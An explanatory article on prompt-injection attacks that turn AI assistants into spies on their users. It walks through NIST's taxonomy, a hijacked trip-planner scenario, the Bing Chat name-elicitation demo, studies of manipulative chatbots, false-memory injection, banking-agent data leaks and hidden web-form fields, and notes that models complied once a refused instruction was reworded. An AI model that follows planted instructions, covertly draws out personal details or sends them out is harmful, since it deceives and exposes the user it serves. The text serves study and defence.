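# Attacks that turn an AI assistant into a spy on its own user

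## What is a blended integrity and privacy attack on a user?

In a blended integrity and privacy attack, an outsider places instructions where an AI assistant's large language model will read them, and the model follows them, collecting information about its user and passing it on. An AI assistant combines this model, a program that produces text in response to text, with software that lets it search the web, read mail, keep notes and act on the user's behalf. The term comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which maintains a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. "Integrity" refers to the assistant's corrupted behaviour, and "privacy" to the information the user loses.

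### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model works from a single sequence of text called its context. The context usually begins with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the deployer, the person or company that sets up an assistant using the model. The rest consists of the user's messages, the model's own replies, and anything the surrounding software has fetched, such as search results, a PDF, or the body of an email. An agent is a system in which the model can use tools. The model writes a request for a tool, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. This often repeats many times before the user sees an answer.

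A language model receives both commands and material as text, and has to work out from the wording which parts to act on. It can therefore treat a sentence in a web page as an order if it reads like one. A well-built conventional program, by contrast, keeps its code separate from the files it opens. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) compared feeding untrusted pages to a model with executing arbitrary code. They pointed out that earlier work had assumed that the person prompting a model was its user. In the attack they named indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model will read, without interacting with the assistant directly.

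Tools supply the rest of what the attacker needs because they let the assistant both read information and send it out. An assistant that can open a mailbox can also send a message, and even a web search sends text to someone else's server. The attack requires a way to send data out and private information to send, which the assistant can get by reading the user's mail or by asking the user.

### NIST's definition

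The current final edition of the taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), sorts attacks on generative AI by the attacker's aim. Some attackers want to stop other people from using the system, and some want to get round its owner's restrictions. The other two aims are integrity violation and privacy compromise. In an integrity violation, the attacker forces the system to "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce output that serves the attacker's own. In a privacy compromise, the attacker gains unauthorised access to restricted information that is part of the system, such as its training data, or to sensitive information the model can reach, such as the documents in a database it consults.

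Vassilev and colleagues also use the term "primary user", which their glossary doesn't define. Their distinction between direct and indirect prompting attacks shows that it means the person the assistant is serving at the time, as distinct from the model's developer, the deployer and everybody else. In a direct attack, the primary user is the attacker, who types the hostile instructions into the assistant. In an indirect attack, the attacker is a third party, and the primary user is often the victim.

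Section 3.4.3, on privacy compromise through indirect injection, describes two cases. In the first, an attacker makes the model leak information from a restricted resource, such as private data the user has given it to process. In the second, "a blend of integrity and privacy attacks", the attacker gathers information about the primary user by "instructing a model to obtain and then leak that information".

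Obtaining information differs from leaking it, because a leak can expose only what a system already holds. A fact that exists only in the user's head becomes available to the attacker once the assistant asks for it and the user answers, so the corrupted behaviour creates the record that the attacker then takes.

NIST lists two techniques. *Compromising connected resources* (NISTAML.039) targets private information in whatever the system can access. NIST's examples are an assistant inside an email program that forwards certain messages to an attacker's inbox, and one that sends out a user's uploaded data by requesting a web address the attacker controls. *Leaking information from user interactions* (NISTAML.036) targets what the user supplies in conversation. NIST's example is a demonstration by Greshake and colleagues in which planted instructions directed Microsoft's Bing Chat to persuade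 its user to reveal a name.

The user-interaction technique is always a blend, but the connected-resources technique is only sometimes one. It is a blend when the assistant has to obtain the information, for example by searching five years of mail for a home address. If the assistant sends off a PDF it already has open, it only leaks the information. Vassilev and colleagues do not say which technique belongs to which case. Their index lists both techniques only under privacy compromises and gives the blend no identifier of its own. A reader who starts from the integrity side of the index will find only the general entry for indirect prompt injection.

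NIST described much of this before it had a term for it. The January 2024 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024) divided privacy compromises into "information gathering" and "unauthorized disclosure". Information gathering included two examples from Greshake and colleagues: a chatbot that persuades its user to reveal personal details, and a personal assistant that takes them from the user's email with no human involved.

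The 2024 edition had no way to classify any of this as an integrity attack. Its section on integrity dealt with false output, such as wrong summaries, disinformation and answers that contradict their own sources. It distinguished these attacks, which corrupt the model's main task, from the more common injections that add "a malicious side task". It also had a separate heading, abuse violations, for fraud, malware and manipulation. The 2025 edition drops that heading from its treatment of indirect injection and moves much of the content under integrity. Integrity now also includes hijacking an agent so that it performs the attacker's task "instead of (or in addition to)" the user's. Stealing an address while planning a holiday fits that wording but would have fitted the older wording badly, which is probably why a "blend" first appeared in 2025.

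The techniques changed too. The 2024 edition listed three, and despite their names (one was "interacting in chat sessions"), all of them described ways for information to leave the system. The 2025 edition groups techniques by where the information comes from and mentions the ways out under each heading. This arrangement is more useful for working out what an assistant puts at risk, since the first step is to establish what it can find out. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition, which concentrates on attacks on agents and adds an index for them. The draft is open for comment until 18 December.

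### A trip planner, stage by stage

Suppose a user asks an assistant to plan four days in Lisbon. The assistant can browse the web, read and send email from the user's account, and use persistent memory, which is a set of notes it keeps from one conversation to the next. It looks for places to stay and opens a dozen pages. One is a guide to the city's neighbourhoods, and its owner has added a passage telling any AI system that reads it to find out the user's employer and home address and pass them on.

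The attacker first takes control of the assistant. The software copies the page into the context, and the model treats the instructions in the passage as part of its job. This violates the assistant's integrity, though nobody has lost any information yet. The user is unlikely to notice, and the passage may not be visible on the page. Greshake and colleagues found that instructions hidden from human readers still worked when Bing Chat read a page from a browser's sidebar. Meanwhile, the assistant continues planning, which helps the attacker because the user would become suspicious if it stopped finding hotels.

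The assistant then obtains the user's address and employer. It may ask where the airport transfer should pick the user up and whether their company has a rate with any of the hotel chains, which are reasonable questions about a trip to Lisbon. Or it may search the user's mailbox, where a delivery receipt shows the address and an email signature shows the employer. It may also have both in memory already, from an unrelated conversation months ago.

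In the last stage, leaking, the assistant sends the two facts through an exfiltration channel, which is any route by which data leaves the system and reaches the attacker. The channel could be an email, a request to a web address that contains the facts, or a link to such an address that the user clicks.

An attack that fails at the last stage leaves the user with an assistant that has pried and told nobody. For the attacker to gain anything all three stages have to succeed, so the chance of a complete attack is a product:

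P(attack succeeds) = P(takeover) × P(obtaining, given takeover) × P(leaking, given both)

Suppose a model follows the planted passage in 50% of attempts, finds the user's address in 80% of those, and sends it to the attacker in half of the cases where it finds it. The attack then obtains the address in 20% of attempts (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5). Researchers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal, so the figure depends on which goal they state. In this example, a test that counts takeovers would report 50%, while one that counts stolen addresses would report 20%.

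The stages can also be spread across several conversations. Greshake and colleagues noted that an attack can persist across sessions if the model copies the injection into its memory. A page the assistant read while planning the trip could then still influence it weeks later, when the user mentions a new job.

### Neighbouring attacks

Several other attacks resemble this one closely enough to cause confusion. The table sets them in the same trip-planning scene.

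| Attack | Who gives the hostile instruction | What the assistant does | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended attack | The owner of the web page | Finds out the user's employer and home address, then sends them out | Facts about the user |
| Plain leak | The owner of the web page | Sends out a passport scan that the user uploaded for the booking | A file that the system already held |
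| System prompt extraction | The user | Recites the travel company's standing instructions | The deployer's trade secret |
| Misleading the user | The owner of the web page | Recommends a fraudulent hotel | Influence over the user, but no information |

System prompt extraction is the easiest to tell apart, because the victim is the deployer rather than the user. It is often easy to carry out. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. NIST also classifies it as a privacy compromise, so a figure for "privacy attacks" on language models may not concern users' privacy at all.

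The line between a plain leak and a blended attack is thin. An assistant that sends off a passport scan on a stranger's orders has also failed to do its job properly, so in a loose sense every leak through indirect injection mixes integrity with privacy. The distinction still matters because it affects how much the user can lose. In a plain leak, the user can lose only what the system already held for the task, and can limit that by uploading less. In a blended attack, the user can also lose whatever the assistant can look up or draw out, including things the user never thought of as part of planning a trip.

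An attack that misleads the user can expose private information without being a blended attack. NIST counts it as an integrity attack when a hijacked chatbot sends people to a site that imitates a log-in page. The user then types a password into the attacker's form, but the assistant has neither obtained the password nor sent it. If the assistant asks for the password itself and then transmits it, the attack is blended, although the two might feel much the same to the user.

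Practitioners' lists also separate the two halves. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranked prompt injection first and sensitive information disclosure second in its August 2026 list of risks to applications built on language models. The article treats disclosure mainly as an accident, in which users enter sensitive data and the system later exposes it. An assistant that searches for the data because someone instructed it to doesn't fit neatly under either entry.

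### The attacker

In NIST's threat model for the blended attack, the attacker is a third party who does not interact with the assistant directly. They need no account on it and no access to the model's internals. They control some text that the model will read while it works. NIST calls this capability resource control and distinguishes it from the ability to query the model, alter its training data or change its parameters.

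Greshake and colleagues describe several ways to use that capability. An attacker can place text on a public page and wait for a search to find it, perhaps after working to raise the page's ranking. They can email the text to someone whose assistant processes incoming mail, or trick users into pasting it into the conversation. An attacker who sends an email chooses the victim beforehand, while the owner of the Lisbon guide targets anyone planning a trip and learns who the victims are only when their information arrives.

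Greshake and colleagues judged that prompt injection requires less expertise and money than other attacks on machine learning, and almost no knowledge of the model. They also observed that an attacker may not have to script the attack. Given only a goal, the model might start the conversation, imitate persuasion techniques and issue search queries by itself. They based this observation on qualitative trials with models from early 2023 and did not measure how often it happens. They expected more autonomous systems to make such attacks easier.

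Greshake and colleagues mention credentials, personal information and chat histories as data an attacker might want, for financial gain or surveillance. A user's employer and home address would serve either purpose, because they make a fraudulent message more convincing and help a stalker find the user.

In this model, the attacker gets into the user's mailbox through the assistant, which has the user's permission to open it. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because someone without its legitimate authority tricks it into using that authority on their behalf. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST's recent design principles for agent identity address this kind of attack by name.

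In this attack, someone other than the user instructs the assistant, which distinguishes it from a case where an assistant misbehaves unprompted. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defined a "control incident" for agents in training and evaluation. The term covers significant actions that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed (*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, 2026). National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that actions resulting from prompt injection count as instructed. The hijacked trip planner's actions are therefore not a control incident under this definition, even though the planner is no longer doing what its operator wants.

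NIST also assumes in its definition that the third party is an outsider, but a dishonest deployer can do the same harm more directly. A company that offers a free trip planner could instruct the assistant in the system prompt to find out where each user lives and works, and keep the answers. The user loses the same two facts without any injection, so training a model to ignore instructions it finds in web pages does not protect them. In NIST's scheme, the application's designer is the higher-trust party whose prompt an attacker subverts, but here the designer wrote the harmful instruction. The attack needs no takeover, and it may not need a leak either, since a deployer who runs the service can often read the conversation anyway.

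## How can an assistant be made to draw information out of its user?

A planted web page and a dishonest deployer's system prompt both end up in the model's context, and either can direct the model to get the user to disclose information through conversation, which is called elicitation. To the user, this looks like an assistant asking about the task it is helping with, as helpful assistants often do.

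In the Lisbon trip planner example, suppose the context contains an attacker's instruction to find out who the user works for. The attacker supplies only the goal, and the model comes up with the questions. When the user next writes, the model bases its reply on the whole context, including both the goal and the discussion of hotels. It might recommend two hotels and ask whether the invoice should go to a company. If the user names the company, the model has its answer. If the user says the trip is private, the goal and the failed attempt remain in the context that the software sends to the model at the next turn. The model can then try a different question, perhaps asking whether the user's employer has a Lisbon office where they could work for a day.

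A refusal therefore sets the attacker back very little. Nobody has to watch the conversation or think of the next question, and an honest travel agent might ask any of these questions, so a filter also has trouble catching them.

### Bing Chat in 2023

Greshake and colleagues tried this on Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4. They imagined an attacker, such as a government trying to identify journalists or whistle-blowers, who plants text on pages those people are likely to read. To avoid exposing anyone, they put the text in a web page on their own computer, let Bing's browser sidebar read it, and played the user themselves.

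The planted text instructed the model to learn the user's real name and to be persuasive without raising suspicion, but it suggested no topics or techniques. In the published session, the user asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered and asked whether the user had any plans. The user said they only had work, so it asked what kind. When the user said they were a journalist, it asked what they wrote about and whether they used a pen name or their real name. Once the user gave a name, Bing Chat urged them to open a link and provided an access code that it claimed to have generated from the name.

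The model pursued the planted goal throughout the session. If the user did not give the name when first asked, the model could ask again later.

Greshake and colleagues offered only qualitative evidence. They said a success rate would depend on how often users' requests triggered the planted text and how convincing the model stayed over many follow-up questions, but they left measuring it to later work and called for user studies. They reported that their instructions often worked on the first draft, even with spelling mistakes, and that the model was sometimes blatant in trying to get information. The demonstration used GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so it is mostly of historical interest. It also couldn't show whether a user unaware of the experiment would have answered the model's questions.

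### What 502 people told a chatbot

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested this in a randomised controlled trial, reported in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*. They built twelve chatbots by combining four system prompts with three open models (Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 3), and assigned each of 502 participants to one of them. The participants, recruited through the site Prolific, had used AI chatbots before. They knew that they would chat with a bot and give feedback, and they could talk about whatever they liked. They learned the study's real purpose only afterwards, when they could withdraw their data.

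One system prompt was benign. The "direct" prompt instructed the model to ask openly for personal information at every turn. The "user-benefits" prompt instructed it to handle the user's request first and then ask, on the theory that people trade privacy for usefulness. The "reciprocal" prompt instructed it to add sympathy, reassurance about confidentiality and short stories about people in a similar position, on the theory that people disclose more to someone who seems to be sharing too.

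A second language model then counted the personal details in each conversation, using a list of 103 categories. Its coding agreed well with a researcher's on a sample of 60 conversations. For the last column of the table, Zhan and colleagues compared what participants had told the bot with their Prolific records and confirmed that 40 participants had given false details.

| Chatbot | What its system prompt asked for | Personal data obtained | Share of the 40 confirmed fakers |
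|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Ordinary conversation | Close to none | 7.5% |
| Direct | Open requests at every turn | The most, level with user-benefits | 40% |
| User-benefits | Help first, then a request | The most, level with direct | 42.5% |
| Reciprocal | Help, sympathy and shared stories, then a request | Less than those two, clearly more than benign | 10% |

Reciprocity is the best strategy only if the attacker cares about the quality of the information, though Zhan and colleagues call it the clear winner. The two blunter bots collected more, but their users trusted them less, thought they asked for too much, and more often admitted to giving false or incomplete answers. Some said so in the chat. One gave a first name and added that it was fictitious for safety reasons. Users of the reciprocal bot were no more likely to report false or incomplete answers than users of the benign bot,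 and they rated it just as trustworthy and its questions just as relevant.

Many participants noticed the blunter bots' prying. They expressed discomfort in about a third of the conversations with the direct bot and a fifth of those with the user-benefits bot, and one said they felt interrogated, but they mostly kept answering. Hardly anyone complained about the reciprocal bot, although a few people found its stories inauthentic, and one told it that it was just an AI and had no need to know. All three malicious bots asked for personal data about equally often, so the difference in complaints came from how they asked. Participants took questions that followed from what they had just said as ordinary conversation, but they noticed when a bot asked for their name and age in the middle of careers advice.

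People mostly gave away mild details. Age, hobbies and country came up most often, followed by gender, nationality and job title. Health conditions and income appeared less often, either because users held back or because the bots seldom asked. A scammer could use all of this, but the trial provides little evidence about whether a chatbot could obtain a password.

To find out whether conversation itself made a difference, Zhan and colleagues showed another 50 people an optional form that promised a more personalised chat in return for personal details. Twelve (24%) filled in any of it. In conversations with the largest model, 39 of 40 people disclosed something to the user-benefits bot and 40 of 43 to the reciprocal one. Only three people completed the whole form, and all three had lied. The researchers also compared this 6% completion rate with the more than 80% of direct questions that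 people answered in conversation, but this comparison is less informative than the first because one figure counts people who answered everything and the other counts questions. People also told stories in the chats. One participant who wanted honeymoon advice ended up describing how the couple had met at 16 and saying that her mother still opposed the match.

The larger Llama model obtained more information than the two small models, but its users didn't rate the privacy risk any higher. They did feel that it asked for too much, partly because it asked several questions at once. Mistral's model tended to ask for information in the first two or three rounds and then only answer the user. All these models date from 2024 or earlier. The trial covered a single conversation with each person, so it can't show what someone might tell an assistant over months of use.

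### Going after one particular fact

It is harder for a bot to get a specific piece of information from a user than to collect whatever the user reveals. *Power of Words* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) studied the harder case with 84 people, three models (GPT-4o and two sizes of Qwen) and three kinds of task. The attacker in this study again writes the system prompt, but also controls the software around the model.

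That software adapts to the user in explicit steps. At each turn, one call to a language model estimates how willing the user seems to be to disclose information and how precise their answers are. A simple rule then selects a conversational strategy, such as moving gradually from a harmless topic towards the target or stating something false about the user to prompt a correction. Another call estimates how intrusive the next message would seem, and the software rewrites the message if the estimate is too high. Bing Chat appeared to run the same loop without this software, which splits it into parts that an engineer can adjust.

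The adaptive version obtained the targeted information in 73.3% of attempts on average. Zhang and colleagues also report that conversational strategies roughly tripled targeted disclosure (a 205.4% increase) compared with a bot that tried to be discreet but used no strategy. The users did not detect the manipulation. They tended to assume the bot needed the answers to give good advice, and they rated the attacking bot as more empathetic and trustworthy.

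The sample of 84 people was small for three models and three tasks, and success depended considerably on the task. The results still agree with those of the larger trial on the most important point for defence, which is that people judge a question by whether it fits the conversation, and a capable model is good at making questions fit.

### Dishonest deployers and custom chatbots

In both trials the attacker was the deployer, and becoming a deployer takes little effort. Zhan and colleagues point to platforms such as OpenAI's GPT Store, Poe, FlowGPT and character.ai, where anyone can publish a chatbot by writing a system prompt for a model that somebody else runs. They say OpenAI's store alone has more than three million custom chatbots.

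The models' safety training did not prevent this. All the models in the trial refused a plain instruction to ask users for personal information, but all of them complied once the researchers reworded it. To check whether the result might extend to commercial models, Zhan and colleagues ran the same system prompts on a 2024 version of GPT-4o with invented user messages, and its replies were similar to those of the models in the trial. For ethical reasons, they did not publish a malicious bot on a real store, so they can't say whether a store's review process would have caught it. They cite earlier research that gives some reason to doubt it would. That research found that third parties could collect conversations from OpenAI's custom chatbots and that OpenAI struggled to enforce its privacy policies in the store.

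A custom chatbot can also connect to outside services. A travel bot might legitimately send the user's dates and departure city to its creator's server to look up fares, but it can also use that connection to send unrelated details, such as the name of the user's employer.

Zhan and colleagues recommend that stores audit for this kind of behaviour and that assistants warn users about what they are disclosing. They are wary of leaving users to protect themselves, and their results support this caution, since the participants who saw the risk mostly answered anyway. Automatic warnings are difficult too, because they depend on judging whether a disclosure suits its context, and a reciprocal bot creates a context in which disclosure seems suitable.

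### When the instruction comes from a third party

The participants' behavior should carry over fairly well to an attack through a planted web page. They couldn't see the system prompt, just as the user of a hijacked trip planner can't see the planted text, so in both cases people react only to the questions. If anything, a person with a real trip to book has more reason to answer than someone chatting for a $4 fee.

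A third party has a harder time than a deployer getting the model to follow such an instruction. A deployer's instructions come at the start of the context, where models are trained to look for instructions, and nothing there contradicts them. A planted instruction appears in the middle of a task, and the system prompt may forbid what it asks for. The model has to follow it anyway and keep following it for several turns, which Mistral's model did not always do even when the instruction was in its own system prompt. A third party also can't install the software that Zhang and colleagues used to choose strategies, so the model would have to choose them unaided.

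Cui, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *VORTEXPIA*, tested this half. Their attacker fits NIST's threat model and controls only outside material that the application reads. Their attack, which shares the paper's name, relies on a false memory. The planted text presents invented personal details as things the user has already supplied, so that asking for them looks to the model like a routine repetition. The attacker chooses the categories. The longest list had thirteen:

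- name, gender, age and marital status
- phone number, email address and home address
- occupation, medical history and preferred physical activity
- bank balance, bank card PIN and email password

Tests of the attack covered six models, all from Chinese developers: DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi-K2, Qwen3-32B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. The user's messages were mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions about cryptography. In the main tests, the system prompt forbade the model to ask for any private information. In one example, Kimi-K2 solved a geometry problem and then asked for the user's full name, gender, phone number, medical history and favourite sport.

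The headline success rate, 90.9% on the larger Qwen2.5 model, is an average of scores given by two language models. No people took part in the test. The two models scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how far it asked for private information, taking into account the number of questions, their sensitivity and how likely a user would be to answer. One of the judges was the larger Qwen2.5 model itself, which gave generous scores. When Cui and colleagues attacked DeepSearch, an open-source research tool, the Qwen2.5 judge put the success rate at about 98%, while the other judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, put it at 66%. The average over both judges and a second application was 86%.

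Their other measure, the matching rate, is sturdier, because human annotators checked it:

matching rate = categories the model asked about ÷ categories the attacker wanted

On the two models tested, the share of listed categories that replies asked for stayed above 90% for lists of up to ten and averaged 87.2% for the full thirteen, or about eleven categories.

The ban in the system prompt failed, and the reasoning text that DeepSeek-R1 produces before its answer gives some idea of why. In a published example, the model weighs the ban against the planted task for several pages and settles on asking only about health and exercise. In its final answer, it promises to respect privacy guidelines but then requests all five items, including name and phone number. Cui and colleagues found that smaller models often refused outright, while those with stronger reasoning tended to comply in more detail.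 On the hardest mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B sometimes failed to return to the planted task after solving the problem.

They also tested a detector, a language model that outputs its confidence that a prompt contains an injection. Its average confidence was 99% for a crude injection with an instruction to ignore everything before it, and 45% for VortexPIA. These figures are not detection rates, because the number of attacks caught depends on the score at which an operator raises the alarm.

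Cui and colleagues also ran the three malicious strategies from Zhan and colleagues through these tests, and VortexPIA scored about 2.4 times as high on average. The detector flagged the reciprocal prompt least often (34%), but that prompt did poorly as an attack, although it had worked very well on people. It may be less effective when it comes from outside. The result could equally be due to the scoring, which rewards many blunt requests in a single reply and gives no credit for a patient approach over ten turns.

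So a third party can make a model ask for personal information, at least with these models from 2025, and people do answer chatbots that ask. But the two results describe different ways of asking, so multiplying them wouldn't show how often the whole attack would work. A list of five personal questions after a geometry problem is abrupt and unrelated to the task, and those qualities put people off in the randomised trial and led them to lie. The list probably has more in common with the form that 76% of people declined to fill in. Cui and colleagues also tested only the asking. They assumed that the developer would train a later model on the user's answers and that the attacker would extract them from that model. A test of the whole attack would use an injection like theirs, a conversation like the one on Bing Chat, and users who don't know about either.

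### What the user never said

An assistant can sometimes infer what an attacker wants to know from other things the user has written, without asking for it. For example, a user who wants to be back from Lisbon before half-term ends, and would rather not fly from Stansted again, has probably revealed that they live in or near the east of England and have a child at school.

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first comprehensive study of this ability in language models. Earlier research on privacy and language models had concentrated on whether a model might repeat personal data from its training. Staab and colleagues instead examined text that a model receives while in use, and concluded that models could infer personal attributes from it on a scale not possible before. According to Zhan and colleagues, the attributes included location, income, age and sex, and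 the models included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama models. Staab and colleagues also considered chatbots that steer a conversation with apparently harmless questions to get answers that allow such inferences. Anonymising the text and training the models to behave well were both ineffective protections at the time. These results are three years old, and models have become more capable since.

A model that can infer personal details doesn't have to ask for them directly. It can ask about the airport and the school holidays instead of the address, so the user has no sensitive question to refuse and a filter has no request for an address to detect. Inference also weakens the defence that many participants in the trial chose, which was to be vague. Someone who says only that they come from a small city may give away the rest by describing their job and commute. It is less clear how well lying protects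 people, and Zhan and colleagues note that researchers have hardly studied it.

The researchers wanted to publish their participants' conversations but decided to keep them private because the details might identify people. They could easily replace names and addresses with placeholders. But a person might mention finishing a doctorate in one year, a promotion three years later and a popular online course during the pandemic, and that sequence could be enough to find them on LinkedIn.

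An inference can be wrong. A wrong address is useless to a stalker, but a fraudster who writes to ten thousand people can tolerate many mistakes.

### Can simulated users stand in for people?

Trials with people are slow and expensive, and extracting secrets from someone who hasn't agreed to it raises an ethical problem. One alternative is to have a language model play the user. An attacker's assistant can then question thousands of invented people overnight without exposing any real person's secrets.

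*PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) measured how closely such stand-ins match the people they imitate. It used the answers of 1,000 real users from five published studies of privacy and AI, on subjects such as medical chatbots and the permissions people give to agents. The study gave nine models a description of each user, drawn from the person's demographics, experience with AI and stated attitudes to privacy, and asked them to predict that person's answers to seven to ten questions about sharing data. Predictions had to match the answers exactly on most scales, and come within 15 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

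The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 40.4% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing on a five-point scale. Larger models, longer reasoning and instructions to apply established theories of privacy made almost no difference. A person's stated attitudes were often not the best guide to what they would share, which fits the privacy paradox, in which people who say they worry about their data give it away anyway. People with the most experience of chatbots were the hardest to simulate, and they are presumably also the most likely to have an assistant connected to their email.

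Simulation might still be useful for estimating success rates. Flemings and Annavaram scored predictions about individuals, but a success rate needs only the overall proportion, which a simulation can get right even when it is wrong about most individuals, if its errors cancel out. Their test does not show that the errors cancel, and there is some reason to expect that they would not, since a model that takes people's stated concerns at face value will simulate them all as more guarded than they are.

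The benchmark is also easier than the real task in one respect, because it compares answers to questionnaires, and a person who ticks "rarely" when asked how often they share their phone number may still type it into a friendly conversation. Live conversation needs a separate comparison, and *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) sets out a framework for one. It includes checking whether simulated users mention the same sorts of things about themselves as real ones do, such as their age, illnesses, family, plans and political beliefs. This check is sensible, but simulated users could mention an illness as often as real people do and still not hold back in the same situations. A simulated user's address is only a detail someone wrote into its description, and whether the simulated user withholds it depends on how the model interprets that description.

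Researchers can therefore use simulated users to find out what an assistant will ask, and to compare two versions of an attack or a defence before trying the better one on people. But they can't yet use them to predict reliably how many people would answer. The same doubt applies to the judges in the VortexPIA tests, whose scores included a guess at how likely a user was to comply. The best evidence on how many people would answer is still the two trials from 2025, in which the attacker wrote the system prompt both times.

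## How can it gather what the user has already entrusted to it?

An assistant with access to a user's mail, files and past conversations can often find what an attacker wants without asking the user. The user then has no odd question to notice or refuse.

Some of the user's information is already in the model's context when the attack begins, including the conversation, any uploaded files and sometimes notes from persistent memory. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, a 2024 blog post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, said that an assistant with memory might store a user's name, age, home town, tastes and web searches, and that ChatGPT's memory was on by default. His later post, Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, reported that ChatGPT also placed information from past chats in its system prompt. Anyone who wrote a web page or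 PDF that ChatGPT read could therefore extract it. Copying something out of the context requires no search, so nothing unusual appears in a log of the assistant's tool calls until the data leaves.

For everything else, the model has to call a tool. The table shows what each source might give the owner of the Lisbon guide.

| Source | How the model reaches it | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
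| Current conversation | Already in the context | The dates when the user's home will be empty |
| Uploaded files | In the context once the software opens them | Passport number and date of birth |
| Persistent memory and past chats | The software loads them, all at once or when they seem relevant | Employer, an illness, a legal dispute last spring |
| Mail and calendar | A search tool | Home address, from a delivery receipt |
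| Logged-in web pages | A browser that uses the user's open sessions | Bank balance and past orders |

Some of these sources also accept text from strangers. Anyone can send an email or a calendar invitation, so one inbox can contain both an attacker's instructions and the secrets the attacker wants. The Hacker News, a security news site, describes a weakness in Google's Gemini Enterprise, called GeminiJack, that attackers could use to obtain corporate data by planting instructions in an email, an invitation or a shared document.

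### What a banking agent gave away

An agent also comes across personal data while doing ordinary work. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) measures how often it passes that data on. The tests use a fictitious bank from AgentDojo, a standard test environment for attacks on agents. The bank has 11 tools and 16 user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a text file or changing the address on an account.

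The material the agent read contained a planted instruction to email some of the customer's details to an outsider before finishing the task. The researchers wrote four versions of the instruction, requesting the account balance and address, the balance and password, all three, or the password alone. Pairing each version with each task gave 64 trials per model.

They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Llama 4, all of which newer models have since replaced. The attack succeeded in about 20% of trials with most of them and in 40% with Llama 4. For most models, it also reduced the share of the customer's own tasks completed correctly by 15 to 50 percentage points, which a real customer might well notice.

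The models protected passwords much better than other details. The request for a balance and address succeeded in 93% of trials with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 55% with Llama 4, but the request for a password alone failed with every model except Llama 4. Adding the balance to the password request raised the success rate, mainly because Alizadeh and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any sensitive item leaked, and the agent often sent the balance but withheld the password. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 4 leaked the password in response to this combined request, in three and two of the 16 tasks respectively. When the request also included the address, most models leaked a password at least occasionally.

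A further test with other sensitive details, including card and passport numbers, showed a similar pattern. The models' caution seems to depend much more on the kind of data the attacker names than on whether a stranger should receive a customer's data at all. The Lisbon traveller's employer and home address may therefore be easier to extract, because they sound fairly harmless.

The published code for this further test appears to count a detail as leaked if it shows up in the agent's output, so in some successes the agent may have shown the data to the customer without emailing it to anyone.

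Alizadeh and colleagues then wrote 32 more tasks, making 48, and tested them on GPT-4o. The attack worked in roughly 15% of trials for most categories of task. It succeeded more often when the customer wanted to look something up or change their security settings, and less often when they wanted to transfer money. An agent that is already fetching account details needs few extra steps to carry out the attack, and the attacker's request looks less out of place.

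Planted text also worked more often when it correctly named both the user and the model, succeeding in 16.8% of trials, compared with 12.7% when it named neither. Using a wrong name worked slightly less often than using none. Someone who emails a chosen victim can supply the victim's name more easily than the owner of a public web page can.

The researchers tried four defences on GPT-4o. The table gives the attack's success rate and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

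| Defence | Attack success, 16 tasks | Attack success, 48 tasks | Tasks completed, 16 tasks | Tasks completed, 48 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 11.4% | 87.5% | 81.2% |
| Marking tool results as data | 7.0% | 10.3% | 78.8% | 73.1% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool call | 0% | 7.3% | 25.0% | 79.1% |
| A detector that halts the agent | 0% | 1.5% | 43.8% | 47.9% |
| Allowing only the tools the task needs | 3.1% | 1.0% | 50.0% | 83.3% |

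These percentages come from few trials; 7.8% is five out of 64. The two zeros are also weaker evidence than they seem. With the user's request repeated, the agent completed only a quarter of the original 16 tasks, so it may have failed at the attacker's task for the same reason it failed at the user's. On the larger set, the agent worked properly again, and the attack succeeded again. The detector stopped nearly every attack, but with it the agent completed fewer than half of its tasks.

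Restricting the tools worked best on the larger set, where it didn't reduce the number of tasks completed. An agent that only has to look up an interest rate doesn't need email, but the trip planner does because it has to write to hotels. This defence therefore protects least when the user's task involves sending messages.

### Personal details in web forms

Some tasks require an agent to hand over personal details, and the attacker only has to change where those details go. To book a hotel, the agent must type the guest's name, address and telephone number into a web page. *EIA* (2024), short for environmental injection attack, describes two ways an altered page can collect them.

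In form injection, the attacker adds a form with an instruction to enter a particular detail there. In mirror injection, the attacker copies an element the agent is already looking for, such as the box for an email address. The copy has the same style and the same kind of name as the original, and differs only in an instruction added to the code that describes it. The similarity makes it harder for the agent to tell the two apart, and mirror injection also works on pages without forms.

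The false field then submits its contents automatically. The agent carries on with the booking, so the user gets the hotel room and sees no sign that anything went wrong.

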